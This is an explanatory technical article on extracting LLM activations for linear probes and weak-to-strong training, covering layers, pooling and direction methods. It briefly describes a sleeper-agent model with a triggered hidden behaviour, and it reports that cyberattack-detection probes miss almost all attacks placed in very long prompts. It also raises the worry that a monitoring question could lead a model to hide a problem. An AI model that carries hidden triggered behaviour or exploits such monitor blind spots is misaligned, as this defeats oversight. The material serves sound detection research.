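# Choosing Internal Model Representations for Probing and Weak-to-Strong Training

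## What is a representation, and why must one be chosen?

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that stands for an input when someone trains a model on it. An old-fashioned spam filter might represent an email by how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs in it. Researchers who work with large language models usually take the numbers from inside the model instead. As the model processes a text, it computes intermediate results that hold a lot of information about the text. A single paragraph produces millions of these results, so researchers have to decide which to keep and how to combine them.

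Probing and weak-to-strong training both depend on the choice of representation. In probing, researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal numbers to detect a property of the text, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. In weak-to-strong training, they train a capable model on labels produced by a less capable one, and measure how far the stronger model surpasses the weaker one.

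### From text to residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. At any depth, a token's vector is the sum of its original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

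Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one token's residual stream into another's, and in the usual kind of language model it does so only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network of its own, then works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

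After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. Any number the network computes along the way is an activation, and people also use the word for a vector of these numbers.

Because attention only runs forwards, the vector at the fifth token holds nothing about the sixth, and only the last token's vector can draw on the entire text. Because layers add to the stream, information stays there unless a later layer removes it, so neighbouring layers tend to hold much of the same content. The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. This is why researchers mostly look for directions, meaning weighted combinations of coordinates,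 and don't expect any single coordinate to mean something by itself.

Now for the count. Take a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, and give it a text of 100 tokens. The residual stream alone yields

$$32 \times 100 \times 4{,}096 = 13{,}107{,}200$$

numbers. That leaves out the insides of the attention and MLP parts, and an MLP is typically four times as wide as the stream. In the largest models the stream itself runs to tens of thousands of dimensions.

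Feeding all of these numbers to an ordinary linear classifier is impractical for two reasons. First, the classifier needs a fixed number of inputs, but each extra token adds another 131,072 numbers. Second, with thirteen million adjustable weights and a thousand labelled examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit even shuffled labels perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned anything. Keeping only the last token at one layer reduces the input to 4,096 numbers, about 0.03 per cent of the total. Averaging over the tokens at that layer gives a vector of the same size with different contents. These are different representations of the same text in the same model, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

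### The function h and the head on top of it

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a compact notation for this. A representation function $h$ takes an input $x$ and returns a vector $h(x)$. A second function $f$, the head, turns that vector into a prediction, so the complete model is $f(h(x))$. When the head is linear it has the form

$$f(h(x)) = w \cdot h(x) + b ,$$

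where training picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ and leaves $h$ alone.

The choice of $h$ limits what a linear head can learn. If two inputs have the same $h(x)$, the head gives them the same prediction, even if their true labels differ. And even when $h(x)$ contains the necessary information, a linear head may not be able to use it. For example, suppose $h(x)$ consists of two numbers, and the correct label is "yes" exactly when they have the same sign. No linear head can solve this task. But if we add the product of the two numbers to $h(x)$ as a third entry, a linear head can solve it with a positive weight on the product and zero weight on the other entries. The product adds no information about $x$, but it changes what the head can learn.

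Xue and colleagues give three reasons for focusing on linear heads. First, practitioners often train linear heads on fixed vectors. Second, fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task, often behaves approximately like training a linear model on features made from the network's gradients. Third, their predictions held in experiments where they fine-tuned entire language models, well outside the linear setting of their theory. The second reason matters most for the theory, but it also seems the most likely to fail in a particular case, because the quality of the approximation depends on the model and the task.

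### Probes, AUROC and steering

A linear probe is a linear head on the activations of a frozen model, whose weights no longer change. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical use at Google DeepMind, detecting prompts that ask Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe takes the vector at every token of a prompt, at one fixed layer near the middle of the model, scores each vector with the same $w$, and averages the scores. Because the scoring is linear, this is equivalent to choosing $h(x)$ as the average of those vectors. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system can step in before the model answers. The probe adds very little computation, since the model computes those activations anyway, and the team's findings fed into probes that Google has deployed.

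Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is easy to compare across probes, but it doesn't show how many false alarms to expect at the threshold an operator uses.

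A high AUROC also does not guarantee that a direction represents the intended concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The experimenters used two sets of prompts unrelated to the trigger. Both sets asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, with "yes" as the answer in one set and "no" in the other. They subtracted the average activation of the "no" set from that of the "yes" set to get a direction. Scoring new inputs along this direction detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99 per cent. MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation was that triggered and untriggered inputs lie so far apart that many directions would separate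 them. This is useful for detection, but it is a reason to doubt that the direction captures how the model represents danger.

More generally, a successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations. It doesn't show that the model makes any use of the property, which may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in the output. Steering is the usual way to check. The researcher picks a direction $v$ and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

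$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If adding a "refusal" direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, then something along that direction influences refusal. Even this evidence is partial, as Barez and colleagues note, because one push can disturb several features at once.

### Weak-to-strong training

The second use of representations comes from a worry about supervision. Companies train today's assistants partly on human judgements of their answers, but humans may be unable to judge the work of much more capable systems. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) proposed a small-scale version of the problem that involves three models, with a weak model in place of the human.

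1. The weak supervisor is a small model that the researchers fine-tune on true labels. They then collect its predictions on fresh examples, mistakes included.
2. The strong student is a larger model that they fine-tune on those predictions.
3. The strong ceiling is the same larger model, fine-tuned on true labels. It shows what the strong model could have done with perfect supervision.

The standard score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

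$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}} .$$

If the supervisor's accuracy is 70 per cent, the student's is 80 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is (80 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that drops to 65 per cent scores −0.25. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, chance differences in the student's accuracy have a large effect on the PGR. With a supervisor at 88 per cent, a difference of one percentage point would change it by 0.5, so it helps to check the raw accuracies too.

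Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4, when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half the performance gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Researchers still use performance gap recovered (PGR) as a target. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to improve it using two small open Qwen models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gain vanished in production, so a PGR close to 1 on one pair of models does not yet show that a method works generally.

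A student can beat the source of its labels even though it is trained to copy them. Burns and colleagues propose that the labels only have to elicit capabilities the strong model already has. In terms of $h$, the strong model's representation already separates right answers from wrong ones along some direction, and even labels with many errors are enough to identify it.

By the same reasoning, the analogy has a weakness, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge. Their strong models may lack the features needed to imitate a small model's errors. A future system would probably have a detailed representation of human behaviour, and could much more easily learn "what a human would say" instead of the truth.

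### Why both uses depend on the same property of h

In Xue and colleagues' version of the setup, the student and the ceiling use the same representation function, $h_s$, and the same kind of linear head, and differ only in the labels they are trained on. A probe is also a linear head on a representation, usually trained on labels from people. In each case, the researcher needs to know which patterns of labels a linear function of $h(x)$ can reproduce, and which of those patterns will generalize to new inputs.

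A good representation for probing makes the true concept easy to express. A good representation for weak-to-strong training also makes the supervisor's mistakes hard to express in any way that carries over to new inputs. A richer representation can make the concept easier to express, but it can also make the mistakes easier to express in a way that carries over.

A probe uses a frozen model, so its $h$ is fixed. But when researchers fine-tune the whole strong model, every layer's activations change during training, so there is no fixed $h$ and anyone analysing the run has to choose a substitute. For their experiments of this type, Xue and colleagues took the model's activations from before fine-tuning, normalised them layer by layer, and concatenated them into one long vector, an activation map.

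### "Simple" and "principled" extraction

Xue and colleagues called the activation map a "simple heuristic" and suggested that future work try "more principled" definitions, naming gradient-based kernels and representation engineering. We call an extraction simple if it follows a convention, such as using the last token, a middle layer, or all the activations. We call it principled if it follows from a stated objective, which lets us ask whether the resulting $h$ achieves that objective. Four such objectives appear in this literature.

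- Best separation. Find the direction along which examples with a concept lie furthest from examples without it, relative to how much each group varies.
- Strongest effect on behaviour. Search for the vector that changes the model's output most when added to its activations. Barez and colleagues note that such searches generally take far more computation than subtracting two averages.
- What fine-tuning can learn. Describe each input by how the model's output would respond to a small change in every weight; these are its tangent features.
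- What generalises from a finite sample. Keep the part of the representation whose statistics in the available data match those of the whole population. Xue and colleagues call this the principal representation, and in their theory it governs predictions on new inputs.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Representation Engineering* that what works for reading a concept out of a model may not work for controlling it, so a direction that suits the first objective can be a poor choice for the second.

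A principled choice of representation is not necessarily better than a conventional one. Its objective may be wrong for the job, or may need more data than anyone has. The principal representation, for example, is defined in terms of the population, which nobody observes, so Xue and colleagues approximated it by keeping the directions or coordinates with the largest variance, above a cut-off that they had to choose. A convention, such as the fixed middle layer in the Gemini probes, may have survived because it works.

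Representation engineering, one of the two "principled" options, shows how unclear the distinction is. In their basic method for reading a concept, Zou and colleagues ask the model how much of the concept a text contains and record the activation at the last token. They then take the differences between the activations for pairs of texts and compute the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. The concept score for a new activation is its dot product with this direction.

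So the method works on ordinary activations and by default reads them from a conventional place. Its objective also differs slightly from the user's. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation, which is the concept's direction only if the paired texts differ in little else. Zou and colleagues report that pairing helps most under that condition. In their tests on truthfulness, they also used a few labelled examples to choose which layer to read and to determine which end of the direction meant "true". It makes more sense to apply the two labels to each step of an extraction (the layer, the tokens, the pooling of many tokens into one vector, the direction) than to a whole method.

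## Which layer, which tokens and which pooling should be read?

Even the conventional way of extracting a representation requires several decisions: where within a layer to read, how deep in the model to read, which tokens to use, how to combine them, how to scale the values, and whether to join several layers. Each decision discards information, which matters if that information encoded the concept.

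### Where in a layer, and how deep

Most researchers read the residual stream after a complete layer. That vector is the sum of contributions from many parts of the network, so it doesn't show which part contributed what, and large contributions can hide a small one. The alternative is to read one term of the sum, such as the output of a single attention head. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes an earlier method by Li and colleagues that trains one probe per head and keeps the heads whose probes are most accurate on validation data. This locates the information more precisely, but it misses anything that an MLP or a discarded head contributed.

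Choosing a layer involves a trade-off. In early layers, few attention steps have brought information from the rest of the text to the token that the probe reads. In the last layers, the model is preparing its next-token scores and may overwrite information that isn't needed for them.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) made the most systematic measurement of how well probes work at different depths, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They probed three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) at ten depths. The probes had to detect whether an answer was true, whether a Yelp review was positive, and whether a trivia question was "unknown", meaning the model gave no correct answer in six attempts. This table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the three models at six of the depths.

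| Depth (share of layers) | Truthfulness | Sentiment | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.821–0.886 | 0.831–0.915 | 0.650–0.782 |
| 0.25 | 0.894–0.931 | 0.920–0.957 | 0.885–0.918 |
| 0.375 | 0.938–0.958 | 0.960–0.979 | 0.911–0.942 |
| 0.4375 | 0.960–0.968 | 0.964–0.980 | 0.915–0.945 |
| 0.625 | 0.948–0.961 | 0.964–0.972 | 0.919–0.948 |
| 0.875 | 0.937–0.949 | 0.955–0.967 | 0.915–0.943 |

Very early layers are clearly worse, but from three-eighths of the way through the model, the AUROC for any one model and concept varies by at most 0.04 across layers. Sadeghi and Becker chose a depth of about 0.44 in advance, and its AUROC was within 0.006 of the best layer's in every case. Later layers do slightly worse on truthfulness and sentiment, but for "unknown" in Llama the deepest layer they tried was the best.

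Other studies found different best layers. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that a layer about 75 per cent of the way through GPT-4o worked best. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio selected layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for high-stakes situations. They suggest that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers. This is plausible, but three behaviours, each tested on a different dataset, can't establish it. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, tried three candidate layers per model and selected the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B but the one halfway through Mistral-7B.

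So no single depth is best for every model and concept. But Sadeghi and Becker's curves are so flat that many of these "best" layers are probably only slightly better than their neighbours, so a middle layer is a sensible default for detection.

The choice of layer matters much more for steering than for probing, and a layer that is good for reading a concept can be nearly useless for changing the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker pushed Llama's activations along the truthfulness direction by a tenth of their length, and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the best wrong one. The push raised this margin by 0.455 at layer 10 but by only 0.011 at layer 28, where a probe still had an AUROC of 0.937. For sentiment, the late layers steered best, perhaps because that test measured only the next word.

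### Which tokens to read

The last token is the usual choice because it alone can draw on the whole text. However, its representation mainly serves to predict the next token. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) tests several ways of reading Llama3-8B for next-token prediction on short stories. The correct token was among the top ten guesses 90.6 per cent of the time with the last token, 56.0 per cent with an average over tokens and 32.2 per cent with a maximum. If the concept being probed is irrelevant to the next token, the last token's representation may contain little information about it.

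Chat models wrap each message in formatting tokens, so the last token may not be a word. In the high-stakes training data that Bajwa and Poesio used, formatting tokens made up 53 per cent of all tokens. The researchers removed them because they were identical in both classes and diluted any average. For deception, they went further and read only the assistant's reply, because the system prompt explicitly described the assistant as honest or deceptive. A probe that read the prompt could have succeeded by detecting the word "deceptive".

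Reading a few tokens at the end is a compromise, with mixed results. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses two large models to compare the last token with averages over the last five tokens, the last ten, and the question alone. On one dataset, the averages often matched the last token at middle layers and sometimes slightly beat it. On the other, they were less stable and often did worse.

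### Adding a question before reading

A researcher can get the model to represent the concept at the last token instead of searching for the token that holds it. Tillman and Mossing call this prompted probing. They append a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?", ask for a yes or no, and train a probe on the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. Zou and colleagues' method for reading concepts also asks the model a question, but it finds the concept's direction without labels.

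Tillman and Mossing tested prompted probes on harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. The prompted probes beat ordinary last-token probes, most clearly when labelled examples were scarce. Prompted probes trained on English also still performed well on other languages. Comparing the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" was a strong alternative when there were few labels, but the probes did better once there were enough, by a wide margin on wrong answers.

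If the question comes before the passage, the model can take it into account while processing every token, but it has to process the passage again for each new question. Putting the question only after the passage takes less compute because one pass over the passage serves for all questions. Checking for twenty kinds of content then takes one long pass and twenty short ones, instead of twenty long ones. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question after the passage gave almost as large an improvement as putting it before.

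The wording of the prompt also matters, especially for last-token probes. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, built probes for environmental, social and governance (ESG) content in sentences from company reports and news. They tried seven prompts on the governance task, from the bare sentence to full definitions of the concept. Depending on the model, accuracy varied between prompts by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points for last-token probes and by 0.6 to 2.4 points for probes that averaged over tokens.

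Prompted probing reads activations from a second pass in which the model is doing the monitoring task, so they are weaker evidence about what the model represented when it first handled the text. Tillman and Mossing also worry that the monitoring question might prompt a future model to hide a problem. A probe on the original activations could not have this effect.

### Four pooling rules and a ten-token example

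Write $h_t$ for the activation at token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens. The common rules are

$$h_{\text{last}} = h_T, \qquad h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad (h_{\text{max}})_j = \max_t h_{t,j},$$

$$h_{\text{att}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot h_u}} .$$

Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate $j$ separately. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights determined by a learned vector $q$.

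People also use "max pooling" for a different procedure, which scores every token with the probe and keeps the highest score:

$$s_{\text{max}} = \max_t \, w \cdot h_t .$$

The order of pooling and scoring matters for maxima but not for averages. If one token has the activation (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), the coordinate-wise maximum is (1, 1), which neither token had. That maximum also depends on the choice of coordinates, and the coordinates have no special status in the residual stream.

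Now suppose that one token in a ten-token text carries the signal. Ordinary tokens have probe scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the signal token scores 5 higher. Averaging shrinks the difference between a text with the signal and one without it to 0.5, but shrinks the standard deviation only to about 0.32, so the AUROC is about 0.87. Taking the highest score instead raises the AUROC above 0.99, because the highest of ten ordinary scores is only about 1.5 on average. Reading just the last token works only if attention has copied the signal there.

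Both rules become unreliable when the text grows to 1,000 tokens but still has only one signal token. The signal token now raises the average by only 0.005, so a threshold of 0.25, which was reasonable for short texts, misses almost every case. The maximum produces too many false alarms, because a few of 1,000 ordinary tokens will score high by chance. A threshold of 3 gives a false alarm on about 1 per cent of ordinary ten-token texts, but on about 74 per cent of ordinary thousand-token texts.

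Attention pooling also dilutes the signal in long sequences. If $q \cdot h_t$ is 5 for the signal token and 0 for the others, the signal token gets 94 per cent of the weight in a sequence of ten tokens, but only 13 per cent in a sequence of 1,000.

### The Gemini probes on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems with their cyberattack probes. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long-context, then tested them on prompts padded with code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came before the code, after it, or just before the last block of code.

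For each design they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also set the alarm thresholds on that data, which contained no long prompts. The last column below averages errors over all their tests, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Probe | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
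|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | Average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | Learned weights over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Linear, moving average | Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| MultiMax | Highest token score for each of several learned directions | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Windowed attention | Learned weights within ten-token windows, then the highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
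| Attention, also trained on long prompts | Learned weights over the whole prompt | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The results closely match the toy example. Averages over the whole prompt miss nearly all the attacks, whether or not their weights are learned, while maxima catch them but raise more false alarms. Windows avoid most of both errors because only nine neighbouring tokens dilute the signal, and one odd token has less influence than on a plain maximum.

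The last row shows that an attention probe can handle long prompts if its training data include them, so its failure in the second row comes from the change in length between training and use. But training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. When Kramár and colleagues used public datasets whose training and test texts came from the same source, ordinary attention probes were among the best, with a median AUROC of 0.975 against 0.969 for versions that used MultiMax. Windowing therefore helps mainly when prompts are longer in use than in training.

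Results also vary a good deal between similar designs. A MultiMax probe with twenty learned directions raised false alarms on 82 per cent of the long ordinary prompts, so taking a maximum can fail even when the probe was trained that way.

### Why studies disagree about max pooling

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about max pooling on short texts. Sadeghi and Becker compared it with last-token reading for truthfulness and sentiment in their three models. Max pooling was worse in all six cases, by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness and 0.04 to 0.08 on sentiment. In the ESG study, Hazenoot and colleagues got their best results with max pooling on the social and governance tasks and with the last token on the environmental task.

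The two papers tested different kinds of max pooling. Sadeghi and Becker computed a direction from last-token activations, applied it to every token and kept the highest score. Activations in the middle of a text have a different mean and spread from those at the last token, so a comma might score high along that direction for reasons unrelated to truth. The maximum would then select the comma in both true and false answers. Hazenoot and colleagues took the maximum of each coordinate and trained a new probe on the resulting vectors, so the probe could adapt to the effects of max pooling.

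Sadeghi and Becker interpret their result as showing that a direction fitted at the last token doesn't carry over to other tokens, and they never fitted one on all tokens. They did try directions computed from averaged activations and scored by the maximum. These never beat the last token, but they too were fitted one way and scored another.

The mismatch probably explains much of the loss, but it can't explain all of it. Tillman and Mossing trained their probes on max-pooled activations, so fitting and scoring used the same pooling, and max pooling still did worse than the last token. Their explanation is that a coordinate-wise maximum makes sense only when individual coordinates mean something, as they are supposed to in a sparse autoencoder. Text length may also contribute, since their moderation passages were often hundreds of tokens long and the ESG texts were single sentences.

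Max pooling has only a small advantage on the ESG tasks. With Qwen-3-8B, it reached an accuracy of 0.922 on the social task, against 0.903 for the last token and 0.911 for the mean. On governance, the best max-pooled probe scored 0.864 and the same model's last-token probe scored 0.860, a difference well within the margin of error.

Where the evidence sits in the text is a better guide than any ranking. Bajwa and Poesio tested this with one model and one pipeline. In their sycophancy examples, the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final answer. The last-token mean-difference probe was best on new data there, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the two mean-pooled probes came last. In their high-stakes examples, where the evidence is spread over the whole conversation, mean pooling with logistic regression reached 0.774, while the two last-token probes reached only about 0.69.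 Sadeghi and Becker's results are consistent with this. With the direction refitted, mean pooling was slightly worse than the last token for truthfulness and no worse for sentiment, which is spread over a whole review.

Agarwal ran the broadest comparison, testing 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models, mostly with passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The best rule, a window-based one called hierarchical pooling, averaged an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. This average gap understates the effect, because on some concepts every rule did well and on others every rule was near chance. On the six concepts of medium difficulty, the gap was 0.042 to 0.113. The ranking of the rules hardly changed between layers, so it is reasonable to choose the pooling and the layer separately. The method for computing the direction mattered more than the pooling, with a difference of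 about 0.15.

The choice of pooling also depends on what the score is for. Hazenoot and colleagues constructed ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences about a concept, and checked whether a probe's score rose with that number. Rank correlations were 0.82 to 0.93 for mean-pooled probes, and 0.61 to 0.89 for probes using whichever pooling had classified single sentences best. This is expected, because an average reflects how much of a text is about the concept, while a maximum mostly reflects whether any of it is.

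In one common design, mean pooling adds nothing at all. Researchers often build pairs of texts that are identical except for a final "Yes" or "No". Attention runs only forwards, so every earlier token has the same activation in both versions, and the difference between the two averages is

$$h_{\text{mean}}^{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{mean}}^{\text{no}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(h_T^{\text{yes}} - h_T^{\text{no}}\right).$$

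This is the last-token difference divided by the length of the text, so long texts count for less. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirms it on 5,030 items, where the two differences pointed in practically the same direction (average cosine similarity 0.99999).

### Scaling the numbers and joining layers

Activation sizes differ enormously between models. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average variance of a coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, and the same penalty has very different effects at these two scales.

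The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This doesn't change what a linear probe without a penalty can fit, because the weights can compensate. With a penalty, standardising makes low-variance coordinates as easy to use as high-variance ones. That helps if the low-variance coordinates encode the concept, but makes the probe worse if they contain only noise.

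Scaling every activation to length 1 is more drastic because it removes any information in the length. For example, (1, 2) and (10, 20) become identical. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging activations scaled this way did much worse than reading the last token, but their comparison changed both the pooling and the scaling.

A single layer can miss a concept whose evidence is spread over several depths. Joining layers end to end, as in Xue and colleagues' activation maps, keeps everything, but it gives the probe many more weights to fit, often for content that neighbouring layers share. Joined layers also need scaling, since the layer with the largest values would otherwise dominate.

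Training one probe per layer and then a small classifier on the probes' scores takes less compute. Hazenoot and colleagues did this with 31 to 59 layers per model. They warn against using the final classifier's weights to locate the concept, because the layers' scores are so strongly correlated that the weights changed from one training split to the next.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) tests pooling in two stages, first over the tokens in each layer and then over the layers. On a dataset of toxic prompts, with Llama-3.2-3B, fixed pooling at both stages gave an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 73.5. Simple learned weights gave 80.5, and a larger attention mechanism with 35 million adjustable weights gave 84.5. The three methods ranked in the same order on two other models.

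These gains show that learned pooling can be worth using, but each version changed how it handled both tokens and layers, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using every layer. In work on gradient-based features, Drechsel and Herbold found that one layer usually performs better than all layers joined. Anyone who joins layers should therefore also report results for the best single layer, chosen on separate data and using the same token pooling.

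## How is a concept's direction computed from activations?

Once a researcher has chosen the layer, tokens and pooling, a single vector $h$ represents each text. The researcher then looks for a direction $w$ that makes the score $w \cdot h$ high for texts with the concept and low for texts without it. Most researchers use one of four methods: the mean difference, the first principal component of paired differences, the Fisher discriminant, or logistic regression. All four use activations alone, unlike methods that build directions from gradients. They can give very different directions on the same data because each has a different objective.

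### The mean difference

Average the activations of the texts that have the concept to get $\mu_1$, average the others to get $\mu_0$, and subtract:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0 .$$

The difference-in-means method has no settings to tune. If each text's score is the dot product of its activation with a direction $w$, the gap between the two groups' average scores is $w \cdot \Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the groups' average activations. Among all directions of length 1, the one that points along $\Delta\mu$ makes this gap largest. The calculation doesn't use how much individual texts vary around the averages.

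Paired texts make the method more precise, because subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) considers an ideal case in which the members of every pair differ by the same vector $v^*$, so the mean difference recovers $v^*$ exactly. But if the texts with the concept also tend to be more formal, formality becomes part of $\Delta\mu$, and collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't remove it.

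### Representation engineering and paired differences

In representation engineering, Zou and colleagues subtract one activation from the other within each pair of texts, normalise the differences and take their first principal component. They use a few labels to fix its sign. They typically use between 5 and 128 pairs. For concepts such as truthfulness, random pairs often work well enough. For behaviours such as honesty, one prompt in each pair tells the model to act honestly and the other tells it to act dishonestly.

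The order of the texts within each pair affects whether principal component analysis (PCA) can find the concept's direction. Suppose every pair differs by $v^*$ plus some noise, and the text with the concept always comes first. PCA normally starts by subtracting the average difference, which removes $v^*$ and leaves only the noise. Zou and colleagues avoid this for behaviours by flipping the sign of every other difference, and random pairing has the same effect for concepts. Some differences then contain $+v^*$ and others $-v^*$, which gives a variance of $\lVert v^* \rVert^2$ along that direction. PCA finds the direction as long as nothing else in the pairs varies more.

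*EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, includes two versions of this method. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations, so every pair contributes two opposite vectors and the concept's direction is preserved. The other applies PCA directly to the positive-minus-negative differences, which is safe only if the PCA step doesn't subtract their average.

PCA needs almost no labels, but it can find the wrong direction. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs can do much worse than average when the sampled texts happen to vary in some superficial way that dominates the first component. Researchers who already have labels therefore have little reason to use PCA.

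Representation engineering also covers controlling a model's behaviour, where adding a fixed direction had a fairly weak effect. Zou and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B scored 35.9 per cent unaided and 42.4 with the fixed direction added. A "contrast vector", which is computed separately for each input, raised the score to 54.0, so most of the gain came from letting the added vector depend on the input. To compute it, the researchers run the input once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, then take the difference between the two activations. This takes more than three times the computation. Fine-tuning a small number of extra weights to imitate the effect reached 47.5 with almost no extra computation at run time.

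### The Fisher discriminant, with a worked example

The Fisher discriminant takes the spread within each group into account. Let $S$ be the within-class covariance, a table of how strongly the coordinates vary, alone and together, around their own group's average. The separation between the groups, in standard deviations of the score, is

$$d(w) = \frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top S\, w}} ,$$

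and it is largest at $w = S^{-1}\Delta\mu$.

If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, $d$ also determines the AUROC. Draw one positive and one negative example at random. Measured in within-group standard deviations, the difference between their scores has mean $d$ and variance $1 + 1 = 2$. The chance that it is above zero is therefore

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

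where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Now take activations with only two coordinates, a mean difference of (1, 1), and within-class variances of 4 and 0.25 with no correlation. Scoring along the mean difference, $w = (1, 1)$, gives:

- a gap of $1 + 1 = 2$ between the average scores;
- a variance of $1^2 \times 4 + 1^2 \times 0.25 = 4.25$, so a standard deviation of 2.06;
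- a separation of $2 / 2.06 = 0.97$, and an AUROC of $\Phi(0.69) \approx 0.75$.

For the Fisher discriminant, divide each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance, which gives $w = (0.25, 4)$. Then:

- the gap is $0.25 + 4 = 4.25$;
- the variance is $0.25^2 \times 4 + 4^2 \times 0.25 = 4.25$, so the standard deviation is again 2.06;
- the separation is $4.25 / 2.06 = 2.06$, and the AUROC is $\Phi(1.46) \approx 0.93$.

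The second coordinate alone would give an AUROC of 0.92, so the mean difference does worse than ignoring the noisy coordinate. When both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, no score of any kind has a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant.

### Logistic regression, and when the methods coincide

Logistic regression models the probability that a text has the concept as

$$P(\text{concept} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}} .$$

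Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Texts far on the correct side of the boundary have almost no influence, so those near it largely determine the direction.

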